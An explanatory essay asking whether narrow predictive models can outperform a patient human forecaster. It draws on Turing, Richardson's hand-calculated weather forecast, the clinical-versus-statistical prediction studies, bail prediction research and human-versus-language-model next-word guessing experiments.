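# Can narrow, specialised AI predict better than a human with unlimited time?

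## What the question means and what unlimited time gives a person

Banks use computer systems to estimate whether a borrower will default, and investment funds use them to estimate a share's return next month. Many of these systems are narrow models, which are trained on recorded outcomes to make one kind of prediction. Suppose a fund collects thirty years of monthly figures on several thousand companies (prices, trading volumes, profits, debts), along with each share's return the following month. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its forecasts fit those returns closely. The fund then feeds in this month's figures and gets a forecast for next month. The question is whether a person with the same figures and unlimited time to study them could forecast as well.

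People who work on AI safety ask this question because some proposals for safe AI rely on systems that imitate people. If other models can predict better than any person could, even with unlimited time, these systems may lose to them wherever good predictions bring money or power.

A human-imitating system here means one trained to give the answer a person would give, rather than the answer that turned out to be true. In a similar case from finance, *Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) examined how well a model can predict fund managers' trades and how those trades performed. Within each manager's portfolio, the positions that were hardest to predict strongly outperformed the easiest. A system imitating these managers would therefore have been most accurate at copying the trades that earned least. However, the managers worked to ordinary deadlines, so the finding doesn't show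 what a system would lose by imitating a manager with more time.

### Three grades of patience

A patient human is a person with no time limit on a prediction task. That still leaves a good deal unsettled, because what the person may do with the time matters more than how much of it there is. Three grades are worth separating:

- Reflection only: the person thinks as long as they like, using what they already know and the case before them. An analyst has one company's accounts on the desk and a career's worth of memory.
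- Reflection with the data: the person may also study every example in the model's training data and keep notes. The analyst now has the thirty years of figures and can sort, plot and compare them for centuries.
- Execution by hand: the person may also carry out any written procedure step by step, including the model's own training algorithm.

Thought experiments about extra time suggest that thinking alone helps less than one might expect. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a room from a Japanese cartoon in which a year passes for the occupants while one day passes outside, and finds surprisingly few uses for it. Some obstacles, such as stale food and ageing, are practical, and we can stipulate them away for a patient human. Others are harder to remove. The occupants cannot run a trial on the outside world, send for a document they forgot, or hear from a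 colleague that their whole approach is misguided, and a researcher can easily lose months without that warning. The room suits self-contained tasks. Gwern names stock-market research as a plausible case, since a team could bring everything it needs on hard drives and spend the time, more or less, in reflection with the data.

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews studies of expertise and finds that practice helps only where people get feedback on how they are doing. It reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while psychiatrists, parole officers and stock brokers perform badly. On this account, novices typically deliberate slowly over the options because they do not know which features of a case matter, while experts mostly recognise the situation. A person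 who can only reflect gets no feedback, so a mistaken belief held at the start can survive any amount of thought. A person who also has the training data can get feedback by covering up the outcomes, guessing, uncovering them and trying again, millions of times if the records allow.

Felin and Holweg (2024) are more optimistic about what reflection can do. In *Theory Is All You Need*, they argue that people think with forward-looking causal theories, whereas AI predicts from data about the past. A good theory can lead a person to a conclusion they would never have reached from the existing data alone. But much of the benefit they describe comes from the new observations and experiments that a theory prompts, and a person who may only reflect cannot carry these out. For that person, a theory about next month's share returns would have to improve the forecast without new evidence.

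### Running a model by hand

If the person carries out the AI's calculations by hand, the question has a definite answer, which comes from the founding paper of computer science. When the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote about a "computer" in the 1930s, he meant a person who calculates. In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) asked what such a person can work out by following rules. He pictured someone writing symbols on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book. He assumed that there are finitely many different symbols, that the person can take in a limited number of squares at a glance, and that they have finitely many "states of mind" that bear on the work. He also assumed that the symbols in view and the person's current state of mind completely determine what they do next, and that each elementary step at most changes one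 symbol or shifts attention to a nearby square. Turing then described a machine that does the same work, with one internal setting for each state of mind. Paulson (2022) therefore points out in *On Turing machines* that the Turing machine is a model of a clerk at a desk, not a design for a device.

Turing argued that a machine can compute whatever a rule-following person can. He conceded that any such argument rests in the end on intuition about what people do when they calculate. The converse, that a person can compute by hand whatever a machine can, is less open to doubt, because each step of a machine consists of reading a symbol, consulting a table and writing a symbol, and a person can do all three. A narrow model is a program that does arithmetic on numbers of fixed length, and even the random choices in its training come from a list that somebody could print out. A person with unlimited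 time and paper who makes no mistakes can therefore run any narrow model by hand and match its forecasts exactly, so no narrow model can predict better than such a person.

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. Turning a company's figures into a forecast uses each parameter roughly once, in one multiplication and one addition. A network with 1 million parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 2 million operations. A person doing these by hand at 10 seconds each, without sleeping, would need 20 million seconds, or about 230 days, for a single forecast.

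Training takes far longer. For each example, the person must do a forward pass and then a backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as long as the forward pass. Together, the two passes take about 6 operations per parameter. With 10 million examples, each used once, the total is about 6 × 10¹³ operations, or 19 million years.

The condition about slips is demanding. Someone who makes one error per million operations, which would be remarkable, has only about a 14% chance of completing a single 2-million-operation pass without a mistake. Checking every step raises that chance but takes more time.

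### Richardson's forecast

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson attempted something like this. His 1922 book *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* includes a forecast he calculated by hand. Forecasters at the time largely relied on searching an index of old weather charts for one that resembled the current chart, and assumed the atmosphere would behave as it had then. Richardson instead described the air at each point by seven numbers (pressure, temperature, density, water content and three components of wind) and wrote down seven equations for how they change. He divided the atmosphere into columns about 200 km across, each with five layers. Starting from observations made at 7 a.m. on 20 May 1910, he calculated the changes over six hours in two columns over central Europe.

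Richardson did the arithmetic in France during the First World War, between journeys as an ambulance driver, with a slide rule and a table of logarithms. He wrote that it took "the best part of six weeks". In *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, the Irish meteorologist Peter Lynch (1993) notes that Richardson's other figures imply about 960 hours of work, which would be nearly 23 hours a day for six weeks. Richardson more likely worked ten hours a week for about two years.

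Richardson calculated a pressure change of 145 hectopascals in six hours near Munich, when the pressure had barely changed. According to *Richardson's Forecast* (Lynch, 2022), his value was two orders of magnitude too large.

To find out why, Lynch programmed Richardson's equations into a computer and gave it the same starting data. According to a review of his book in American Scientist (2007), he first aimed to reproduce the wrong answer, and he did. Richardson's few arithmetic slips had made no difference. The problem was in the starting data, where small errors in the wind readings had left the winds out of balance with the pressures. In the equations, this imbalance produces large, fast gravity waves, which are normally slight in the real atmosphere. Richardson had calculated the brief pressure change caused by these waves and extended it over six hours. When Lynch filtered the waves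 out of the starting data and left the method unchanged, the predicted change in pressure fell to less than 1 hectopascal, in good agreement with the barometer reading.

Richardson knew that one person calculating alone could never keep up with the weather, so he imagined a hall of 64,000 people sharing the sums. Lynch later estimated that the whole globe would need 204,800. If Richardson's 64,000 could divide the work perfectly, they would finish one pass through the million-parameter network in about five minutes and its training in about 300 years. Computers have since solved the problem of speed. The first computer forecasts, in 1950, took about 24 hours to calculate 24 hours of weather, and Lynch reports that a mobile phone has since repeated one of them in less than a second.

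### Running a procedure and finding a pattern

Richardson carried out his procedure almost faultlessly and still misjudged why it had failed, even though he had written it himself from physical laws he understood very well. He blamed the wind data, which was partly right, but a reviewer, F. J. W. Whipple, suspected fast-moving waves. Someone who executes a trained neural network by hand starts with much less understanding. The parameters are a million unlabelled numbers, and doing the arithmetic in the right order does not reveal what any of them is for.

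In his paper, Turing imagined, for a different purpose, a person doing a calculation who completes one step at a sitting, leaves a note on how to continue, and forgets everything else. The result is the same as if he had remembered it all. A different person could do each sitting, and none of them would need to know that the sums had anything to do with shares. The group would forecast as well as the model, even though no member had found the pattern or could say when it might stop working.

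Weather forecasting also helps separate two advantages a machine may have, speed in applying a rule and the ability to find one. The forecaster of a century ago had experience, memory and an index of old charts, which is close to reflecting with the data at hand. Yet Lynch, in *The Origins of Computer Weather Prediction and Climate Modeling*, thinks such a person could not intuit the subtler ways in which moving air carries its properties with it, and could do little more than extend a trend by assuming a steady wind. People had nonetheless found the governing equations, but they could not calculate fast enough to use them. With a narrow model for share returns, the training procedure finds the rule as well as applying it, and quite possibly no person has ever stated that rule.

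A person who executes a model by hand can match its predictions, but this does little to answer the question, because it would be true of any model, including one whose workings nobody could follow. It also doesn't help anyone build a system that imitates humans, because nobody can record what a person answers after 19 million years of arithmetic. The question remains open in two cases, reflection only and reflection with the data, where the person has to find the pattern themselves.

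The line between reflecting on the data and carrying out a procedure by hand is blurred. A person who keeps notes will soon start to count and take averages, and averaging is a written procedure too. The line can reasonably be drawn by whether the person understands what they are doing. An analyst who suspects that indebted companies do worse after interest rates rise, and who spends a decade tabulating the evidence, is still reflecting, while one who fills in a million boxes because the instructions say so is only carrying out a procedure.

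### How to score a prediction

Comparisons between people and models mostly rely on one of four scores.

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | The squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. | A 70% forecast that a share will rise scores 0.09 if it rises and 0.49 if it falls. |
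| Log loss | Minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. | The same 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the share rises and 1.20 if it falls. |
| AUC (area under the curve) | The chance that a random case in which the event happened gets a higher rating than a random case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1. | A model that rates the defaulter as riskier in 80 of 100 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer has an AUC of 0.80. |
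| R-squared | 1 minus the ratio of the forecasts' squared error to that of a simple baseline, usually the average outcome. Higher is better. | Forecasts with a total squared error of 98, against 100 for the baseline, have an R-squared of 0.02. |

The scores measure somewhat different things. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69, which are useful baselines. Log loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh many good forecasts, whereas the Brier score for a single forecast never exceeds 1. AUC depends only on how the cases are ranked, so a model that halves all its probabilities keeps the same AUC, even though those probabilities may now be badly wrong.

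All four are most informative when measured out-of-sample, on cases not used to build the predictor, because a flexible enough model can fit its training data almost perfectly by memorising it. Out-of-sample R-squared can even be negative, which means the baseline predicted better.

### Which errors time can reduce

A standard result in statistics splits a predictor's squared error into three parts, and it helps to show where extra time could make a difference. Write *x* for the information available about a case and *y* for the outcome, and suppose that *y* = *f*(*x*) + *e*. Here *f*(*x*) is the average outcome among all cases with that information, and *e* is whatever remains, which averages zero and has variance σ². A predictor *g* learns from a sample of past cases, so a different sample would have produced a slightly different *g*. Averaged over possible samples and outcomes, the squared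 error for a new case is

E[(*y* − *g*(*x*))²] = σ² + (E[*g*(*x*)] − *f*(*x*))² + Var[*g*(*x*)]

or, in words, irreducible noise plus squared bias plus variance. To derive it, write the error as the sum of *e*, the gap between *f*(*x*) and the average prediction, and the gap between the average prediction and the actual one. Then square the sum and take the average. The cross terms vanish, because the noise in a new case has nothing to do with the training sample and the last gap averages zero.

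No amount of time reduces the noise. The noise sets a ceiling on the accuracy any predictor could reach from the given information, because the rest of the outcome is random relative to that information. This noise ceiling may be very low for share returns. If monthly returns vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the part that the available figures could predict varies with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the highest possible R-squared is 1²/10², or 0.01. The ceiling changes if the information changes. An analyst who has spoken to a company's managers has a different *x*, and therefore a different σ². As Sotala observes about limits to prediction in general, the existence of a ceiling does not mean that people are close to it.

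Bias is the error that would remain on average over all possible samples, for example because the predictor assumes a straight line when the true relationship is a curve. A patient person who has the data can see the curve and correct the assumption. Without the data, reflection reduces bias only if something they already know exposes the mistake.

Unlimited time can reduce only part of a person's variance. One part is inconsistency, such as judging the same accounts differently on different days, which a person can average out by judging each case many times. The rest comes from chance in the sample, and more study can't add to the 360 months in thirty years of data. Unlimited time may even do harm here, because a person who searches those months for centuries will find many patterns that arose by chance and will need a disciplined way to reject them. A person who executes the model by hand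 reproduces its bias and variance along with its forecasts.

### What a fair comparison needs

Many studies report that a model predicted better than people. Such a result is evidence about people with unlimited time only to the extent that the comparison was fair. A fair comparison gives both sides the same information, comparable training on the task and enough time, and scores them against real outcomes.

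Unequal information can favour either side. A model may have thousands of figures that no analyst ever saw, while the analyst may have heard the hesitation in a finance director's voice. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) removes the AI trader's market power and any information advantage before comparing it with human traders. Differences in training are easier to overlook. A narrow model has typically been trained on a very large number of cases with known outcomes, while a professional in the same field may seldom learn how their own judgements turned out. If the professional predicts less well, the reason may be missing feedback more than any limit on human thought.

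The scoring method matters because some studies score both the AI and the human against an expert panel's opinion. These studies cannot show that a model predicts better than the panel, and a model that copied the panel perfectly would get full marks even where the panel was wrong.

No experiment can give people unlimited time, and most of the professionals in these studies spent minutes or hours on each case. The closest substitute is a problem that many people have worked on for a very long time, with records open to all of them and strong reasons to get it right. The stock market and the board game Go are two examples.

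## Clinical judgement, fitted formulas and models of the judge

In his short book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of formulas. In each study, both predicted the same kind of outcome, such as a student's grades or a patient's response to treatment, from test scores and case records. The professional read the material and formed an opinion. The formula was usually a weighted sum, with weights that a researcher had fitted to earlier cases with known outcomes. The formula won or tied in every study, though many psychologists had expected any competent clinician to beat it.

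Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 comparisons of clinical judgement with formulas in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). They distinguish the two methods by how each combines information, so a formula can still include a clinician's impression from an interview, entered as a rating. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close. More experienced clinicians fared no better against the formulas, and clinicians did relatively worse in the studies where they had interview material. Perhaps a conversation is so vivid that clinicians neglect duller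 but more reliable information.

These formulas are narrow models with only a handful of weights each, so they cannot have succeeded by finding patterns too complicated for a person to grasp.

### Three predictors on the same patients

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) added a third method to the comparison, a formula that imitates the clinician. It is therefore the most direct early test of a human-imitating system against a narrow model.

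The data came from Meehl, who had collected the records of 861 psychiatric patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. Staff had diagnosed about half the patients as clearly psychotic and the rest as clearly neurotic. Each patient had also filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Meehl asked 29 clinical psychologists, of varying experience, to rate every patient from these scores alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. He chose this task because it ought to have suited the clinicians. Psychologists believed that the difference between psychosis and neurosis showed up in the overall pattern of scores, so that a high score meant different things depending on the others. If so, a formula that simply added scores together should have done badly.

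For each clinician, Goldberg used regression to find the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that clinician's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses in this step, so the 29 resulting formulas only imitated the clinicians. He compared them with formulas fitted to the diagnoses. One of these, simple enough to work out in your head, adds the scores on three scales (lying, paranoia and schizophrenia) and subtracts the scores on two others (hysteria and psychasthenia, an old term for anxious, obsessive traits). He measured accuracy by the correlation with the diagnosis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

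| Predictor | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 clinicians' average rating | 0.33 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Five-scale formula | 0.44 |
| Best possible weights on all 11 scales | 0.46 |

About 86% of the models predicted the diagnosis better than the clinicians they imitated, and the few clinicians who did better than their models did so by very little. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the remaining cases, 72% of the models still predicted better than their clinicians.

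The models of the clinicians were only slightly better than the clinicians themselves, though. The typical clinician trailed the best weights by 0.18, and the typical model closed 0.03 of that gap, or one-sixth. The formulas fitted to outcomes did much better than most of those fitted to clinicians' judgements.

The formula's advantage varied between sites. Among 92 patients at one site, the typical clinician (0.43) beat the five-scale formula (0.39). The diagnoses are also open to question because they are themselves clinical opinions, though the staff had much more than a questionnaire to go on. Staff who had seen the MMPI results might have let them influence the diagnosis. Goldberg marks three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, and in those the five-scale formula still led the typical clinician, by 0.45 to 0.16, 0.46 to 0.15 and 0.27 to 0.20.

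### Why an imitation can beat the person

A model built to copy a clinician's judgements, without using the right answers, can be more accurate than the clinician, because people become inconsistent when they are tired, bored or distracted.

Suppose that a judge's rating is the sum of a consistent policy and a random part. The policy has a variance of 1 and correlates 0.50 with the outcome. The random part has half that variance, 0.5, and is unrelated to anything else. The ratings then have a variance of 1.5. The random part adds nothing to their covariance with the outcome, but it spreads them out more, so their correlation with the outcome falls to

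0.50 / √1.5 = 0.41

A regression on many of these ratings averages out the random part and recovers the policy, assuming the policy is a weighted sum, so the model of the judge keeps the full 0.50. The model also reproduces any errors in the policy, such as giving too much weight to hysteria. A formula fitted to outcomes need not repeat those errors, so it may predict even better.

Real judges may also use patterns that a weighted sum cannot express, and a linear model of the judge throws these away. Goldberg weighed the two effects with an equation from earlier research on judgement:

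*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *r* is the judge's accuracy. *R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome, *R*ₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's judgements, and *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums. *C* measures how closely the judge's and the outcome's departures from the weighted sum fitted to each match. The accuracy of the model of the judge is *G* · *R*ₑ.

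For the typical clinician, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the clinician, the first term is 0.24 and the second is about 0.05, which add up to the observed 0.28, apart from rounding. So the clinicians did find something real in the shape of the scores, which added about 0.05 to their accuracy, but departing from their own weighted sum lowered it by slightly more, 0.07.

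Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians also cancels the random part and keeps any pattern the clinicians share. The averaged rating did slightly better than a model fitted to it, 0.35 against 0.33. A designer who wants to imitate people might therefore do better to copy the average of many people's judgements, with a model that can capture more than a weighted sum.

### How little the weights matter

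If a model of the judge works by capturing the judge's expertise and removing the noise, its weights should predict better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this, as reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). They put all the variables on a common scale and used common sense to decide whether each should raise or lower the prediction. They then chose the sizes of the weights at random, ten thousand times for each problem. They also tried equal weights.

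| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
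| Values assigned to ellipses by experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights beat those models in all five cases. The judges' weights apparently added little useful information beyond whether each variable raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing which variables to consider but poor at combining them. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

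Equal weights do well because moderate changes to the weights barely alter the ranking. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated and equally variable, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate 0.80. Fitted weights also vary widely from sample to sample when the samples are small. Dawes says it takes 15 or 20 cases per variable for fitted weights to reliably beat equal ones. The table fits this fairly well. With 861 patients, fitting raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.46, but with 111 graduate students, equal weights did better.

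The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying pairs of features (size, eccentricity and greyness) and adding the products, so the true rule was not a weighted sum of the features. People saw the correct answer after every trial, feedback that clinicians usually lack. They learned the task quite well but remained inconsistent, and a weighted sum fitted to their answers still predicted the true values better than the answers did.

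Dawes knew of one published study in which the judges predicted better than the models of them. Forty-three bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which half would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of the officers classified 72% correctly. But some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after Goldberg rescaled them, 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

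The faculty ratings deserve more caution. The admissions committee's opinions correlated only 0.19 with later ratings, but Dawes could make that comparison for just 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. The applicants it rejected never enrolled, so nobody knows whether it was right about them. A committee could be very good at rejecting weak applicants and still look poor at ranking the ones it admitted.

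### Bail decisions

The same difficulty arises, with much more at stake, when judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so the records show outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed this problem using about 750,000 cases from New York City.

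"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" describes a model, made up of many small decision trees, that estimates each defendant's risk from age, current charges and criminal record. For most of the analysis, that risk is failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

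That alone does not prove the judges were wrong, because a judge sees things that the file omits and may have released the more reliable half. To get round this, the researchers relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which means that lenient and strict judges face similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the researchers can use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known, because the lenient judge released them, so the researchers can compare them with the outcomes of the strict judge's 80.

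Strict judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. By following the model's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many extra people.

The best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They also report that violent crime would fall and that these gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities. These figures are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges, because the simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed and has to estimate how they would have behaved.

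The researchers also applied Goldberg's idea on a much larger scale. They trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions and found that following it would have produced better results than the judges' actual decisions did. Whatever else influenced the judges in the courtroom, such as a defendant's manner or their own mood, seems on balance to have made their predictions worse.

The comparison is an uneven test of human ability because the judges and the model each had advantages. The judges had more information about each defendant, but bail hearings are short, and judges seldom get an organised record of what happened to the people they released. The model had data on the outcomes of a very large number of cases.

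### Where people hold their own

Meehl himself supplied the standard objection to relying on formulas. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that he broke his leg this morning can safely ignore it. No sensible formula would include a term for broken legs, because they rarely appear in the data.

Broken-leg cases are hard to recognise. Imagine a formula that gets 70% of yes-or-no predictions right, and a clinician who reverses 10 of its predictions in every 100. In one of the ten, she knows something decisive and corrects an error. In the other nine, she mistakenly thinks she knows something decisive. The formula would have been right in about 6.3 of those nine, and she is right in 2.7, so she loses 3.6 correct predictions to gain one. She would do better than the formula if she reversed only the case where she knows something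 decisive. Dawes recalls that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using the five-scale formula because it made obvious errors. A formula with a correlation of 0.44 will make many such errors, but clinicians made more on average.

Dressel and Farid (2018) raised another challenge in a study of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. They recruited people online with no training in criminal justice and showed them seven facts about each defendant. By majority vote, groups of twenty correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

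Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. In three other datasets, however, the algorithms beat the people. The gap was especially large when participants were not told immediately after each answer whether they were right, which is closer to how courts work. The algorithms also did better than people when both received more risk factors, because they were better at combining the extra information. People did best with a few relevant facts and constant feedback.

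More data and more complicated methods do not always help the models either. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data on several thousand American children and their families to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The data covered the children from birth to age nine and contained thousands of variables. The organisers scored the teams on families whose outcomes they had withheld. The best models reached an R-squared of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression on four variables did almost as well. Different methods tended to make their largest errors on the same families.

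R-squared may be a poor guide to some of these results. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025), a re-analysis that includes the challenge, reports that 21% of families in the training data experienced a layoff and only 6% an eviction. R-squared is hard to compare between outcomes that differ so much in frequency, and the simple models also predicted some outcomes better than others. These problems weaken the ranking of outcomes by predictability more than they strengthen the case for the complex models.

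The challenge did not compare people with models, so it cannot show that a person's judgement would have matched the winners. It does suggest that these records held few complicated patterns that the teams' methods could find with data on a few thousand families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families at length to see what the models had missed. Part of the error came from events after the last survey, which no predictor could have foreseen, and part from circumstances that the survey had not asked about or had measured badly. A patient interviewer might have discovered some of the unrecorded circumstances in advance, but would then have had better information than the models, and the clinical studies give little reason to expect that the interviewer would weigh it well.

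### Would more time have helped the clinicians?

Goldberg's figures allow a rough estimate of what patience would have been worth.

A clinician who can only reflect could reduce inconsistency by rating each patient repeatedly and averaging the results. In the earlier example, the judge who scores 0.41 on one attempt would reach 0.47 after four attempts and 0.49 after ten. The attempts have to be independent, which is difficult for someone who remembers their previous answer. Among the real clinicians, averaging the ratings of all 29 raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. One clinician alone would probably gain less, because averaging across people also cancels out some of their mistaken beliefs, while a single person brings the same beliefs to every attempt. Even 0.35 is well below the five-scale formula's 0.44.

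Most of the remaining gap came from giving the scores the wrong weights, and thinking longer would do little to correct that. A patient's profile doesn't show how much the hysteria scale should count. A clinician could learn this only by comparing many profiles with the eventual diagnoses.

A clinician who has the data is in a much better position. The five-scale formula takes only two additions and two subtractions. It also makes psychological sense, because the scales it adds include the two most closely associated with psychosis, and the scales it subtracts are associated with neurosis. Someone with the 861 profiles, the diagnoses and a few years to work on them could very plausibly find this formula, or one as good, and would understand why it worked. The same is true of the four-variable regression in the Fragile Families Challenge and the ratio of assets to liabilities.

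The bail model is harder to assess, because it combined many variables and learned from far more cases than any judge hears in a career. Simple rules may still capture much of what it found. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting whether defendants will appear in court. The method selects a few features by machine learning, fits weights to them by regression, and then rounds the weights to produce a rule that a judge could apply without a computer. Rounding gives up some precision in the hope of better predictions on new cases. A patient person could plausibly arrive at a similar rule, but only with access to the court records.

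## Guessing the next word of a text

Predicting text should suit people, because most adults have had far more practice at reading than a judge gets at deciding bail, and a reader finds out at once whether the next word was the one they expected. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the American mathematician Claude Shannon asked someone to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and told them the right letter after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly, or 69%. Most of the mistakes came at the start of a word or syllable, where the text could continue in more ways. In another version, the person could consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies, and kept guessing until they found the letter. Given the previous 100 letters, their first guess was right in 80 out of 100 cases.

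Shannon wanted to know the entropy of English, which is the average number of bits (yes-or-no answers) that a perfect predictor would still need to identify each letter. This is the game's noise ceiling expressed in bits. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.76 bits. Shannon estimated from the guesses that it was about one bit.

He had very few guessers, perhaps only his wife. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, repeated the game online with 683 people and arrived at an estimate of 1.22 bits. They note that computer models had by then brought the estimate down to 1.08 bits. The texts were different, but the lower figure suggests that people were missing some regularities in English. Results also varied between people, from 1.29 to 1.90 bits among the 12 who bet on the next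 letter in an earlier study that Ren and colleagues review.

### Perplexity and the estimate of 12

Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers usually score them by perplexity. Perplexity is log loss in another form, so lower is better. To calculate it, researchers convert the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next into bits (minus its logarithm to base 2), average the bits, and raise 2 to that average. For example, if a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, these are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2, and the perplexity is 2², or 4. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the third probability had been 1/1024, the perplexity would have been about 20.

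For some years, people who compared humans with language models often cited a human perplexity of about 12. A 2020 presentation listed this figure next to 20.5 for GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, which made people seem well ahead, since lower perplexity means better prediction. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the figure to a 2017 study whose participants hadn't predicted words but had rated how human various sentences seemed, on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers in that study plotted the ratings against the perplexities of the language models they had, all weak by later standards, then fitted a cubic curve and extended it far beyond the models to get a figure for humans. Cubic curves are unreliable that far outside the data, so the figure of 12 is little evidence of how well people predict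 words.

Shannon's results are a better guide. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the 2022 blog post that became the paper, converts his range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter into a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token.

### Two guessing games

Shlegeris and colleagues, some of whom worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set up two games to compare people with models directly. In the first, a player saw the beginning of a passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and typed the token they thought most likely to come next. The website then showed the right token, and the player guessed the one after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses. Some were Redwood's staff and advisers, and the rest were recruited from a Facebook group and paid $30 an hour.

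| Predictor | Text | First guess correct | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 players | OpenWebText | 29% | not measured in this game |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | OpenWebText | 56% | not given |
| GPT-Neo-125M (125 million) | The Pile | 48% | 29 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B (1.3 billion) | The Pile | 55% | 18 |
| GPT-J-6B (6 billion) | The Pile | 58% | 12 |

The Pile is a different collection of text, so its rows are not strictly comparable with the first two. But even GPT-Neo-125M did better than every player on the players' own text.

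The first guess says nothing about how a player would have rated the other possibilities. The second game tried to measure that, although nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. The researchers used the fact that relative judgements are enough. If *h*(*x*) is the probability a person gives to token *x*, and *y* is the right token, then

*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ [*h*(*x*) / *h*(*y*)]

where the sum runs over all the tokens, including *y* itself. Imagine a language with only three words, in which a person thinks "mat" is twice as likely to come next as "sofa" and four times as likely as "roof". The sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4, or 1.75, so the person is giving "mat" a probability of 1/1.75, or 57%.

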